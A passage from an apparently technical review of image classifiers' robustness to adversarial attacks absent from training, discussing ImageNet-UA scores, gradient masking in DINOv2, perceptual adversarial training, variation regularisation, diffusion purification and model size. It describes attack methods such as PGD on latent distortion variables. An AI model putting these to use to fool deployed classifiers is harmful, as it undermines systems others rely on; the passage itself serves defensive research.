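| L2, budget 4,800 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

L∞ and L2 training both transfer to attacks outside their own norm. L2 training transfers better, raising mUAR from 14.0 to 50.7, but that is still only about half the robustness achievable when the test attack is known in advance. Training on L∞ and L2 attacks together reached 50.9, so adding a second norm gave practically no extra protection against the six withheld attacks.

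L∞ training with a small budget helps against all the attacks. But as the budget grows from 4 to 32, the L∞ score rises from 72.1 to 88.1 while mUAR falls from 42.3 to 31.8, about where it was with a budget of 1. The L2 score falls even further, from 73.6 to 41.9. Kang and colleagues conclude that the networks fit the L∞ attack heavily and so generalise less well to other attacks.

The networks overfitted to the type of change. In ordinary overfitting, a model does well on its training images and badly on new ones. These networks' L∞ scores come from test images, so they did learn to resist L∞ changes in general.

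Lower accuracy on unaltered images, which drops from 83.9% to 70.8% over the same range, could explain part of the decline but cannot be the main explanation. A network that misclassifies an image before an attack will usually misclassify it afterwards too, but the L2-trained network with the largest budget is even less accurate on unaltered images, at 68.3%, and still has an mUAR of 50.5. Another possible explanation comes from Tramèr and Boneh's artificial task, in which a large L∞ budget makes weak features useless, so a classifier has to depend on a few strong ones, which an L1 attacker can reverse. When Kang and colleagues announced the benchmark, they illustrated the effect with the same two norms. Moderate L∞ training improved robustness to L1 attacks, and further training then reduced it.

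A developer who chose the budget by its L∞ score would pick 16, but a budget of 4 gives a higher mUAR and 9.4 points more accuracy on unaltered images. The usual test of a defence can therefore give a higher score to the model that is less robust to attacks withheld from training.

### Attacks that optimise latent variables

The 2023 version uses the full ImageNet dataset of 1,000 classes and has nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new. As Kang and colleagues describe them, all nineteen work in the same way. A differentiable function A takes an image x and a set of latent variables δ, which are the settings of the distortion, and produces the altered image:

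```
altered image    = A(x, δ)
perturbation set = all A(x, δ) with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε
```

The attacker runs PGD on the latent variables δ instead of on the pixels. The norm limits the size of δ, so a small ε can still produce a large change in the pixels. The Wood attack overlays concentric rings that resemble wood grain, and its latent variables are the inputs to the sine function that draws the rings. Glitch greys out the image, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colour channels within each bar. Snow places flakes at scattered points, and the attacker optimises the intensity of each one.

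The benchmark's eight core attacks are Wood, Glitch, Snow, JPEG, Elastic, Gabor, Pixel and Kaleidoscope. Pixel averages the colour within blocks, so the image looks low-resolution. Kaleidoscope overlays polygons and optimises their colours and borders. Developers may use the other eleven attacks to tune their defences.

The new score, Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy (UA2), is simpler than mUAR:

```
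UA2 = average of Acc(A, εA) over the eight core attacks
```

Here εA is a single medium strength for each attack. UA2 does not require training reference networks on the test attacks, which would take a lot of compute at this scale. But it does not show how much robustness is attainable.

### Comparing trained and undefended networks

The table gives accuracy in percent under each core attack. ResNet-50 is a standard convolutional network. ViT-base and ViT-large are vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The L∞-trained networks have budgets of 8/255 for ResNet-50 and 4/255 for ViT-base. DINOv2 was trained on a very large collection of unlabeled images, without adversarial training.

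| Test | ResNet-50, undefended | ResNet-50, L2 training | ResNet-50, L∞ training | ViT-base, L∞ training | DINOv2 ViT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 76.1 | 56.1 | 54.5 | 76.8 | 86.1 |
| JPEG | 0.0 | 39.7 | 6.9 | 52.6 | 14.3 |
| Elastic | 4.4 | 11.9 | 11.8 | 26.3 | 42.6 |
| Wood | 6.3 | 19.4 | 23.9 | 47.2 | 39.7 |
| Glitch | 0.4 | 12.2 | 14.4 | 13.8 | 17.7 |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.1 | 46.2 |
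| Pixel | 0.3 | 9.7 | 5.2 | 11.9 | 17.2 |
| Snow | 0.1 | 15.4 | 15.6 | 27.1 | 14.2 |
| Gabor | 0.9 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 19.5 | 29.9 |
| **UA2** | **1.6** | **13.9** | **10.0** | **25.8** | **27.7** |

Adversarial training transfers to these attacks, raising the ResNet-50's UA2 from 1.6% to 10.0% with L∞ training and 13.9% with L2 training. Kang and colleagues again recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline, but its whole advantage in this table comes from the JPEG attack. Over the other seven attacks, the L2-trained network averages 10.2% and the L∞-trained one 10.4%.

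The ResNet-50's score rose from 6.4 to 7.9 to 10.0 as the L∞ budget increased from 2/255 to 4/255 to 8/255. This is consistent with the 2019 result, where transfer began to decline only at budgets above 8/255.

The ViT-base has a different architecture from the ResNet-50, so its 25.8 is not due to adversarial training alone. ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, allows a fairer comparison. With 89 million parameters, it scored 9.7 without adversarial training and 22.3 with L∞ training at a budget of 4/255, a gain of 12.6 points. The same training added 6.3 points to a ResNet-50. The better architecture raised both the score without adversarial training and the gain from it.

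### DINOv2's disputed lead

DINOv2 has the highest UA2 in the table, although it was not trained to resist attacks. The 2023 paper gives inconsistent figures for it. One table lists 27.7% accuracy against L∞ attacks of 4/255 and a UA2 of 27.2, while another lists 15.3% and 27.7. The second pair is almost certainly right, because the accuracies for the eight individual attacks average 27.7 and an appendix repeats the 15.3%. It looks as if someone copied the UA2 into the L∞ column of the first table.

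A more serious problem with the 15.3% is that it comes from ordinary PGD. When Kang and colleagues used two of the attacks in AutoAttack, DINOv2's accuracy fell to 0.0%, while that of an L∞-trained ResNet-50 fell only from 38.9% to 33.8%. DINOv2's accuracy under PGD also hardly changed as the budget grew, from 16.7% at 2/255 to 14.4% at 8/255, which is a symptom of gradient masking. The ResNet-50's accuracy halved over that range.

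DINOv2 therefore had no real robustness to L∞ changes, and PGD had failed to reveal this. The eight core attacks also rely on PGD, so DINOv2's UA2 may be too high for the same reason. Kang and colleagues report AutoAttack results only for L∞ changes and suggest using AutoAttack more widely in future work.

DINOv2's lead over the ViT-base also depends on one attack, Kaleidoscope, under which DINOv2 keeps 46.2% accuracy and the ViT-base keeps 8.1%. Without Kaleidoscope, the ViT-base leads with an average of 28.3%, compared with 25.1% for DINOv2. Measurement noise is too small to explain these differences, since repeated runs on two ResNet-50s changed UA2 by only about 0.1 points.

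DINOv2 comes surprisingly close to an adversarially trained network. Its accuracy is 42.6% under Elastic and 29.9% under Gabor, both well above the ViT-base's. Among adversarially trained models, robustness to L∞ or L2 attacks correlates with UA2, but several undefended models have a good UA2 and almost no robustness to attacks in any norm.

### Model size, pretraining and other training methods

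Larger undefended networks were more robust to the core attacks. The table shows two generations of ConvNeXt. The newer one, V2, adds a new normalisation layer and self-supervised pretraining, in which a network learns from images without labels.

| Parameters | UA2 of ConvNeXt V1 | UA2 of ConvNeXt V2 |
|---|---|---|
| about 28 million | 5.1 | 9.8 |
| 89 million | 9.7 | 14.9 |
| 198 million | 10.6 | 19.1 |

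Kang and colleagues found that larger models did better against all eight attacks, but the gains shrank as size increased. The next larger V2 model, "huge", scored 17.7, slightly below the one with 198 million parameters. At equal size, V2 scored 5 to 9 points higher than V1, but V2 differs in both its pretraining and its new layer, so their effects cannot be separated. Pretraining on a larger labelled collection made almost no difference, as the 198-million-parameter model scored 19.2 with it.

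Larger models tend to be harder to fool with these distortions. However, none of these ConvNeXt networks had adversarial training, so the results do not show whether adversarial training transfers better in larger models.

Several training methods improved on plain L∞ or L2 training. Most of the tests used CIFAR-10 and a matching set of attacks, because adversarial training on ImageNet takes a lot of compute. The simplest method combined L∞ training with PixMix, a data augmentation technique that blends training images with other pictures. At a budget of 4/255, this raised UA2 from 37.3 to 45.1. It also raised accuracy on unaltered images from 89.3% to 91.4%, although gains in robustness usually lower it. PixMix alone, on a smaller network, reached a UA2 of only 15.0.

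Training on more data helped too. Networks trained on 50 million generated images scored about 51, compared with 41.5 for L∞ training and 45.8 for L2 training on the original dataset. But the networks trained on generated images also used perturbation budgets half as large, so the extra data may not account for the whole difference.

A method that learns which noise to train on, with the aim of resisting several norms at once, scored 51.1. That is about 5 points above the 45.8 of Kang and colleagues' best network trained on a single norm without extra data. They describe a larger increase, from 21.4, but measure it from one of their weaker L2-trained networks. On 100 classes of ImageNet, a combination of perceptual adversarial training and variation regularisation, two methods intended for unseen attacks, scored 29.5, compared with 25.0 for the best norm-trained network.

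Ordinary data augmentation gave smaller gains. CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, raised a ResNet-50's score to about 6 without adversarial training. A combination of two other augmentation methods reached only 1.8.

### Realism and preservation of meaning

An attack on a classifier is a fair test only if it leaves the correct label unchanged. To check this, Kang and colleagues showed attacked images to paid raters, who chose a label from a short list or marked the image as too corrupted. Four raters saw each image, and their majority answer was correct for 95.4% of unaltered images and about 91% of attacked ones. Accuracy was at least 90% for seven of the attacks, but for Glitch it was 80.2%, with 16.0% of images marked as corrupted or ambiguous.

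These results support the claim that most attacked images keep their meaning. They don't measure the gap between people and machines, because picking a label from a short list is much easier than picking one of 1,000 classes. Some of the networks' errors on Glitch are probably on images that people cannot recognise either.

The attacks represent what real attackers do less convincingly. Snow, pixelation and JPEG artefacts occur in ordinary images, but rings of wood grain and coloured polygons were included for variety. Kang and colleagues chose the core attacks because they were diverse and worked against models of different sizes. They wanted distortions that a developer would not have anticipated, and did not try to estimate how often anyone would use each one.

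The benchmark also assumes a white-box attacker, and the advantage of adversarial training depends heavily on this assumption. In the black-box column of the table below, the attacker optimises against an undefended ResNet-50 and then feeds the resulting images to the tested network. The last column uses random settings with no optimisation. All figures are average accuracies over the eight attacks.

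| Tested network | White-box | Black-box | Random settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2-tiny, undefended | 12.2% | 67.7% | 74.7% |
| Swin-small, L∞ training | 21.4% | 50.4% | 58.2% |

Swin is another type of vision transformer. The L∞-trained network does better only against the white-box attacker. Its lower accuracy on unaltered images (71.1% compared with 82.1%) and the different architectures account for part of the difference in the other columns.

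In a comparison of ResNet-50 networks, adversarial training also improved accuracy against unfamiliar distortions that an attacker had optimised, but reduced it on similar distortions that arise by chance. With random attack settings, an undefended network averages 55.2% accuracy, an L2-trained one 43.2% and an L∞-trained one 40.6%. When the attacker optimises the settings, the undefended network drops to 1.6%, while the trained ones drop to 13.9% and 10.0%. The trained networks also do worse than the undefended one on ImageNet-C, a standard test of common image corruptions such as blur and noise.

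Kaleidoscope is a partial exception, because it hardly needs an optimiser. Unoptimised random polygons reduced an undefended ResNet-50 to 6.3% accuracy and an L∞-trained Swin to 10.2%, while an undefended ViT-small kept 47.7%. The attack mostly measures tolerance of heavy clutter. Modern architectures and pretraining seem to improve that tolerance, but adversarial training does not. Kaleidoscope also accounts for DINOv2's lead.

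### Failures behind the average

UA2 gives each attack equal weight, as if attackers chose one at random. If an attacker can try all eight on each image, a network's accuracy cannot exceed its lowest accuracy on any single attack. For the L2-trained ResNet-50, that limit is 0.3%, set by Kaleidoscope, even though its UA2 is 13.9. The limit is 8.1% for the L∞-trained ViT-base and 14.2% for DINOv2. The ConvNeXt-V2 model with a UA2 of 19.2 has 0% accuracy under the JPEG attack.

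The same problem affects mUAR, where a high score on L1 or JPEG can make up for a low one on Fog. *MultiRobustBench*, the 2023 benchmark of 180 attacks, therefore reports both the average and the lowest value of its competitiveness ratio across all attacks. Dai and colleagues also measure how sharply accuracy changes between attacks of similar difficulty, since a defence that works at one attack strength but fails at a slightly higher one would be risky to use. The best defence in their tests kept 3.30% accuracy under its worst attack, according to *Position*, the 2024 paper on attack spaces and procedures.

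Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) applied this stricter standard to the ImageNet-UA attacks in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*. They used the eight core attacks at medium strength, along with four others, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They assume that a developer will encounter new attacks after releasing a model and will then fine-tune the model on them. Their main measure is accuracy on the union of all the attacks known so far.

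They found that plain adversarial training gave poor protection against attacks not yet used in training, and that fine-tuning on a new attack weakened protection against earlier ones. Penalizing how far an attack can move the network's outputs reduced this loss of protection, improving union accuracy by up to 7.85 points. In this setting, the ImageNet-UA attacks are unseen only until fine-tuning begins, so scores after that point measure how quickly a defence can adapt.

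## Defences designed to resist image attacks not seen in training

Robustness to one attack may carry over well to some attacks and hardly at all to others. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, trained a ResNet-50 on one attack at a time and tested each network on four. StAdv warps the image by shifting pixels slightly, and ReColorAdv changes colours by one rule across the whole image. The L∞ budget is 8/255, and the L2 budget is 1, twice the usual one. The last column counts images that withstand all four attacks.

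| Training on CIFAR-10 | No attack | L∞ | L2 | StAdv | ReColorAdv | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| L∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% |
| L2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% |
| StAdv | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| ReColorAdv | 93.4% | 8.5% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 65.0% | 0.0% |

L∞ training provides more than four fifths of the robustness to recolouring that training on recolouring does, but less than a tenth of the attainable robustness to warping. Training on StAdv, a warping attack, gives almost no protection against other attacks. One likely reason is that recolouring changes pixel values in place, as L∞ noise does, while warping moves them. Moving a sharp edge by one pixel makes some values jump from dark to light, which is a huge change in the L∞ norm even though the picture looks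 nearly the same. An L∞ budget large enough to include such changes would ruin the network's accuracy.

### Perceptual adversarial training

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore replaced the norm with a distance that is closer to human vision. Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) compares how a neural network responds to two images:

```
φ(x)             = normalised activations from several layers, joined into one vector
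d(x, x')         = ‖ φ(x) − φ(x') ‖₂
perturbation set = all x' with d(x, x') ≤ ε
```

The normalisation scales the activations at each image position to length 1, then adjusts for the size of the layer. The network that computes φ can be a separate one, such as the early image classifier AlexNet, or the classifier being trained. In the second case, the distance changes as the classifier learns.

To check the distance against human judgement, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people pairs of images for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. Across seven attacks at three strengths, the average AlexNet distance correlated closely with how often people noticed a difference (r = 0.94). The attacks were not all imperceptible. People reported a difference in 42% of pairs altered by ReColorAdv at its standard budget, compared with 4.1% of identical pairs.

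Attacking within an LPIPS budget is harder than within a norm, because there is no simple formula for moving an image back inside the permitted region. The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) turns the limit into a penalty:

```
maximise over x':  L(x', y) − λ · max( 0, d(x, x') − ε )
```

The attack follows the gradient of this expression in steps that shrink from ε to ε/10. If the resulting image is outside the budget, the attack multiplies λ by ten and runs again, for up to five rounds. If the image is still outside the budget after that, the attack pulls it back to the boundary.

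Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) uses a faster version of the attack, with a single round in which λ rises from 1 to 10. This version skips the final correction, so the training images can exceed the stated budget. The training loop is otherwise the usual one. To preserve accuracy on unaltered images, PAT attacks only images that the network already classifies correctly.

With AlexNet as the reference network and a budget of 1, PAT kept 27.8% accuracy under all four CIFAR-10 attacks. Max training on those four attacks reached 21.4% and took about four times as long. On ImageNet-100, with JPEG as a fifth test attack, the version of PAT that uses its own activations kept 32.5% accuracy under all five, compared with 12.3% for L2 training.

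However, PAT did not make the networks robust even to the perturbation set used in training. The CIFAR-10 network trained at a budget of 1 kept only 9.8% accuracy against full LPA at a budget of 0.5. The training attack used 10 steps and the test used 40 steps per round, so training seems to have removed mainly the adversarial examples that weaker searches find.

### Whether the test attacks were unseen

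Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, point out that the LPIPS attack was the strongest in these tests and already includes many of the changes the other attacks make. Laidlaw and colleagues give a similar reason for PAT's success, that nearly every image vulnerable to L2 or StAdv attacks is also vulnerable to LPA. That overlap is weak evidence, because LPA defeats the networks on almost every image. The distances are more informative, since the test attacks moved CIFAR-10 images by an average of 1.13 in AlexNet's LPIPS distance, just above the training budget of 1.

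If coverage explains the results, a smaller training budget should reduce the protection. The next table combines figures from both papers for the same architecture and test budgets. The figures for the two larger PAT training budgets come from Laidlaw and colleagues, and those for the smallest come from Dai and colleagues.

| Training | No attack | L∞ | L2 | StAdv | ReColorAdv | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
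| L2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% |
| PAT, budget 0.5 | 86.6% | 38.8% | 44.3% | 5.8% | 60.8% | 2.1% |
| PAT, budget 0.7 | 80.0% | 35.5% | 41.3% | 33.2% | 71.5% | 16.7% |
| PAT, budget 1.0 | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% |

PAT does no better overall than L2 training at a budget of 0.5, where the average test attack is more than twice the intended size of the training attacks. It resists warping only when the budget is nearly large enough to include the warps, and this robustness comes with a 15-point drop in accuracy on unaltered images.

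PAT with the classifier's own activations is a possible exception. The test attacks were on average 76% larger than the budget, yet the network kept 46.4% accuracy against StAdv and 21.9% against all four attacks. But when Laidlaw and colleagues forced the training images to stay within the budget, accuracy against all four fell to 5.8%. Much of the apparent transfer came from training images that had exceeded the budget.

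A wide perturbation set helps a developer whether or not it contains the next attack, but success inside the set is not evidence of robustness outside it. Dai and colleagues distinguish these cases by comparing a source threat model S, used in training, with a target threat model T, used by the attacker. If T lies inside S, the attacker is "foreseen", even if the search algorithm is new, and the worst-case loss on T cannot exceed that on S. If T contains all of S and more, the attacker is "unforeseen". Where two sets only overlap, as L∞ and L2 do, Dai and colleagues use the union of the two as the target.

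### Bounding the loss on a larger perturbation set

Dai and colleagues split the classifier into a feature extractor h and a final classifier g. They define variation as the largest distance between the features of any two permitted versions of an image, averaged over the data:

```
V(h, N)     = E [ max over x1, x2 in N(x) of ‖ h(x1) − h(x2) ‖₂ ]

L_T − L_S   ≤  ρ · σ · V(h, T)
```

L_S and L_T are the average worst-case losses on the source set S and the target set T. The constant ρ limits how fast the loss can change with the classifier's output, and σ limits how fast that output can change with the features. The proof compares the worst image in T with the worst image in S. Because T contains S, both images lie in T, so their features can differ by at most the variation over T. The two constants convert this limit on the features into a limit on the difference in loss.

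The defender cannot compute V(h, T) without knowing T. Dai and colleagues therefore assume an expansion function s, which caps the target variation in terms of the source variation:

```
V(h, T) ≤ s( V(h, S) )   for every feature extractor h under consideration
s is increasing, and s(0) = 0
```

If such a function exists, reducing variation on the known attack also lowers the limit for the unknown one. But the function may not exist. For example, if S contains only the unaltered image, the source variation is always zero, whatever the variation on T.

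Dai and colleagues prove that, for linear feature extractors, a straight line serves as the expansion function between norms. Its slope depends on how far the target extends beyond the source. Suppose the source is an L2 budget of 0.5 and the target adds an L∞ budget of 8/255. The largest change the L∞ budget allows to a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of 1.74, so the slope is 1.74/0.5, or about 3.5, times B, where B is a limit on how unevenly the extractor stretches different directions.

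There is no such proof for neural networks. Measurements on 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 networks for each source were consistent with a line of modest slope, including for StAdv. But the bound predicted the measured losses poorly. For an L2-trained network under L∞ attack, it gave a loss of 18.5 when the measured loss was 2.65. For another network and attack, it gave 1.16 when the measured loss was 1.51, so the fitted line had not produced a valid upper limit.

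### Gains and costs of reducing variation

The theory suggests adding the source variation to the training loss, with a weight λ:

```
min over f of  average over images [ max over x' in S(x) of L(f(x'), y)
                                     + λ · max over x', x'' in S(x) of ‖ h(x') − h(x'') ‖₂ ]
```

To compute the penalty, PGD starts from two altered copies of the image and pushes apart their features, which in the main experiments are the network's final class scores. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last four columns count an image only if the network also classifies it correctly under the training attack. "All" includes recolouring.

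| Training attack | λ | No attack | Training attack only | L∞, 12/255 | L2, 1 | StAdv | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, 0.5 | 0 | 88.5% | 66.7% | 6.4% | 34.7% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| L2, 0.5 | 1 | 85.2% | 67.4% | 13.4% | 40.7% | 34.4% | 11.8% |
| L∞, 8/255 | 0 | 82.8% | 47.5% | 28.1% | 24.9% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| L∞, 8/255 | 0.5 | 72.9% | 48.8% | 33.7% | 24.4% | 18.6% | 12.6% |

The largest gain is against warping, which lies well outside the source set, so this result is better evidence of transfer than most of PAT's results. The regularised L2-trained network still does far worse than one trained on the test attacks. It reached 11.3% on the union of the four attacks, while a network with the same architecture reached 27.2% after max training on all four.

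The penalty lowered the L∞-trained ResNet-18's accuracy on unaltered images by about 10 points, and a wider network's by 13. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, adding the penalty to L∞ training lowered this accuracy by 6 points and raised union accuracy only from 2.4% to 3.5%. Computing the penalty can also triple the training time. A faster version with single-step attacks retained most of the benefit for L2 training, with a union accuracy of 10.1%.

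The regulariser was more useful when combined with PAT, and the combination also did well on ImageNet-UA. At an LPIPS budget of 0.5, adding the regulariser raised accuracy under all four attacks from 2.1% to 24.9% and lowered ordinary accuracy only from 86.6% to 85.1%. Plain PAT needed twice that budget to reach 27.8%, and its ordinary accuracy at that budget was 71.6%.

Dai and colleagues checked for gradient masking with AutoAttack. Its gradient-free attack found no further L∞ or L2 failures, but the check did not cover StAdv, where the gain was largest. The number of attack steps can greatly affect results for such attacks. A network trained on recolouring without the penalty kept 86.6% accuracy against a 10-step recolouring attack but only 39.1% against 100 steps, compared with 72.9% against 100 steps for a network trained with the penalty.

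### Diffusion purification

Another approach cleans the image before classifying it and doesn't train on any attack. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model, a generative network trained to turn noise into images by gradually removing the noise. DiffPure adds a moderate amount of random noise to the input, denoises it with the diffusion model and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The added noise should mask the perturbation but leave enough of the picture to identify its class.

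On CIFAR-10, with the same architecture and test budgets as Laidlaw and colleagues used, DiffPure scored 70.0% against L∞, 70.9% against L2 and 55.0% against StAdv. Each score is higher than that of the network trained on that attack. Nie and colleagues did not expect the method to handle colour changes, because diffusion models are sensitive to colour.

An adaptive attacker needs the gradient through dozens of denoising steps, and storing every step takes too much memory, so Nie and colleagues approximated the gradient with the adjoint method. *ADBM* (2024) reports that later work found their attack flawed because of this approximation. The paper re-evaluated a version of DiffPure with five denoising steps, which scored 42% to 49% against L∞ attacks, about the same as ordinary L∞ training. The better attack may not account for the whole drop, because this configuration differs from the original.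 The original L2 and StAdv scores relied on the same approximation and are probably too high as well.

Randomness also makes the defence harder to evaluate. When Nie and colleagues replaced the random denoising process with a deterministic one, accuracy against L∞ attacks fell from 70.6% to 39.9% on another network. They took this as evidence that randomness protects the classifier, but the higher accuracy with randomness could also be a sign of gradient masking.

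Evaluation remains difficult in more recent tests. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes two attacks on a diffusion purifier. The first failed to produce useful gradients and left accuracy at 69%. The second took two days on two high-end processors and reduced accuracy to an average of 28.1%, with a low of 21.9%. *NADD* (2026), which presents a newer purification method, also notes that adjoint gradients are inexact, and reports robust accuracy on only 512 images because adaptive attacks require so much computation.

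### Updating a model as new attacks appear

Dai and colleagues proposed continual robust training in 2025, in which the developer sets two limits on the worst-case loss. A looser limit applies just after someone discovers a new attack, and a stricter one takes effect after a grace period for fine-tuning. The model therefore needs some robustness to a new attack before any fine-tuning, and must then quickly learn to resist it better without losing robustness to earlier attacks.

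The penalty in this work is the largest distance between the class scores of an unaltered image and those of an attacked version. A new bound supports it without assuming that one perturbation set contains the other:

```
L1 − L2  ≤  M · average over images [ max over x' in C1(x) of ‖ h(x') − h(x) ‖₂
                                      + max over x' in C2(x) of ‖ h(x') − h(x) ‖₂ ]  +  D
```

C1 and C2 are the two perturbation sets, M limits how fast the loss changes with the scores, and D is a sampling error that shrinks as the number of images grows. The bound has a separate term for each attack, and a developer who knows only one attack can directly reduce only that attack's term. Expecting the other term to fall too again requires an assumption about how the two attacks are related.

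In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, a wide residual network was first trained on L2 attacks, then exposed to StAdv, L∞ and recolouring attacks, in that order. The table shows the results when each update used only the newest attack.

| Latest training attack | Penalty | L2 | StAdv | L∞ | Recolouring | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | no | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% | 1.2% |
| L2 | yes | 69.8% | 48.2% | 34.0% | 65.5% | 31.3% |
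| StAdv | no | 45.5% | 54.5% | 6.1% | 42.0% | 5.9% |
| StAdv | yes | 62.2% | 61.5% | 21.4% | 70.9% | 21.1% |
| L∞ | no | 70.5% | 11.2% | 41.6% | 63.5% | 7.7% |
| L∞ | yes | 69.2% | 47.3% | 42.1% | 68.6% | 36.6% |
| Recolouring | no | 66.5% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 69.0% | 2.5% |
| Recolouring | yes | 61.6% | 25.8% | 27.4% | 69.3% | 19.2% |

Before any update, the regularised network kept 31.3% accuracy under all four attacks, although it had trained on only one. Max training on all four from the start reached 37.4%. The regularised network's transfer is unusually strong, but the StAdv and recolouring tests used only 20 attack steps, so longer attacks might lower the figures.

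The transfer also varied by attack. In a wider test with a weaker penalty, L2-trained networks gained about 17 points each against StAdv and recolouring, but only 2 points on average against the eight core ImageNet-UA attacks. L∞-trained networks did not improve on average against those eight attacks. Penalising the effect of random noise takes less computation than the optimised penalty and gave larger gains against StAdv, but using it during fine-tuning often reduced union accuracy.

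Fine-tuning also erased robustness that had transferred from training on other attacks. Without the penalty, the StAdv update reduced L∞ accuracy from 28.4% to 6.1% before the network had trained on L∞ attacks. The penalty did not stop the forgetting, as the recolouring update shows. Mixing older attacks into each update worked better. One version kept the penalty and used one attack per batch, choosing an attack more often when the network's loss on it was high. The final network had 34.9% accuracy under all four attacks.

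Its initial training and three updates took 26.9 hours in total, compared with 61.1 hours for max training from scratch. Fine-tuning on the worst known attack for each image, without the penalty, took the same total time and reached a slightly higher 36.0%. But its last update took 8.5 hours instead of 3.4, because each update takes longer as the number of known attacks grows. On CIFAR-100 and the ten-class ImageNet subset, training from scratch on all the attacks gave better results than regularised fine-tuning.

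## How model size affects transfer in image classifiers

Larger networks usually have higher robust accuracy against the attack used in training. They may gain less against other attacks, and size may not be the cause of any gain, because larger networks often also have newer architectures, longer training and more data. Tramèr and Boneh's Theorem 1 rules out a benefit from size only for attacks that conflict completely, and attacks bounded in different norms seem to conflict much less on photographs.

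Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, trained networks of several sizes on L∞ attacks with a budget of 4/255. They used AutoAttack to measure robust accuracy against L∞ attacks and two attacks absent from training, L2 with a budget of 2 and L1 with a budget of 75. One of their largest improvements in transfer came from a change that added almost no parameters.

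### Replacing the first layer

Singh and colleagues changed the stem, the part of the network that first processes the image. The standard ConvNeXt has a patch stem, which cuts the image into separate squares of 4 × 4 pixels and converts each into a list of numbers in a single step. They replaced it with a convolutional stem of two layers. Each layer slides a 3 × 3 window over its input, two positions at a time, so neighbouring windows overlap. Both stems reduce the image's width and height by a factor of four, and the rest of the network stays the same. In ConvNeXt-T, the smallest version they trained, the new stem adds 0.1% to the 28.6 million parameters.

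The first row of the table shows the effect when training starts from random weights and uses only random cropping. L∞ accuracy hardly changes, while L2 accuracy rises by 11.3 points and L1 accuracy more than doubles. The later rows add, one at a time, initialization from a normally trained network, heavy data augmentation, and an increase from 50 to 300 epochs.

| Training of ConvNeXt-T | L∞, patch stem | L∞, conv. stem | L2, patch stem | L2, conv. stem | L1, patch stem | L1, conv. stem |
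|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 37.1% | 37.6% | 28.9% | 40.2% | 8.8% | 18.6% |
| + normal pretraining | 41.6% | 42.2% | 42.4% | 42.4% | 18.9% | 19.7% |
| + heavy augmentation | 46.5% | 47.5% | 38.1% | 47.8% | 14.9% | 24.6% |
| + 300 epochs | 48.6% | 49.5% | 38.0% | 48.4% | 14.9% | 24.5% |

With normal pretraining, the two stems transfer about equally well. Heavy augmentation raises L∞ accuracy by about 5 points for both, but lowers L2 accuracy by 4.3 points with the patch stem and raises it by 5.4 points with the convolutional stem. Transfer therefore depends on the combination of stem and training method, and the difference barely shows in L∞ accuracy.

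Singh and colleagues do not know why the stem matters so much. Overlap between windows is not enough to explain it, since a single layer with overlapping 7 × 7 windows left L2 accuracy at 38.4%. In two-layer stems, L2 accuracy rose from 38.8% with a 7 × 7 first window to 44.2% with 5 × 5 and 47.8% with 3 × 3. But the difference between 5 × 5 and 3 × 3 disappeared when they started both networks from full normal pretraining.

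The stem also improved transfer in vision transformers (ViTs), whose patches are normally 16 × 16 pixels. With basic training, it raised the L2 accuracy of ViT-S, a small ViT, from 35.5% to 39.2%. InternImage, a newer network, has a convolutional stem by default. Replacing that stem with a patch stem left L∞ accuracy at 47.0% and lowered accuracy against each of the other norms by only about 1.3 points, so the effect varies a lot between architectures.

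### Small and large networks with the same training

The next table compares three sizes of each architecture after 50 epochs of adversarial training, with normal pretraining and heavy augmentation.

| Network | Parameters | L∞, patch stem | L∞, conv. stem | L2, patch stem | L2, conv. stem | L1, patch stem | L1, conv. stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 29 million | 46.5% | 47.5% | 38.1% | 47.8% | 14.9% | 24.6% |
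| ConvNeXt-S | 50 million | 52.3% | 52.4% | 43.8% | 50.9% | 19.5% | 25.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 million | 54.3% | 54.4% | 48.5% | 50.1% | 23.7% | 24.8% |
| ViT-S | 22 million | 39.2% | 44.0% | 37.3% | 47.1% | 16.2% | 25.9% |
| ViT-M | 39 million | 47.2% | 48.8% | 49.0% | 50.6% | 29.2% | 28.1% |
| ViT-B | 87 million | 50.0% | 52.6% | 52.1% | 54.4% | 33.1% | 31.2% |

Size seems to help a great deal in ConvNeXts with patch stems, where tripling the parameters raises accuracy by 10.4 points against L2 attacks and 8.8 against L1 attacks. With convolutional stems, the same increase adds only 2.3 and 0.2 points. The smallest ConvNeXt with a convolutional stem does about as well against both attacks as the largest with a patch stem. In this architecture, size helps mostly by making up for a poor stem, and testing only patch stems would have greatly overstated its benefit.

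The ViTs improve with either stem. However, the three ViTs started from normally trained networks that had different training recipes, so they differ in more than size.

Longer training makes the contrast between the architectures clearer. The networks below all have convolutional stems. The small ones had 300 epochs of adversarial training and the large ones 250.

| Network | Parameters | No attack | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
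|---|---|---|---|---|---|
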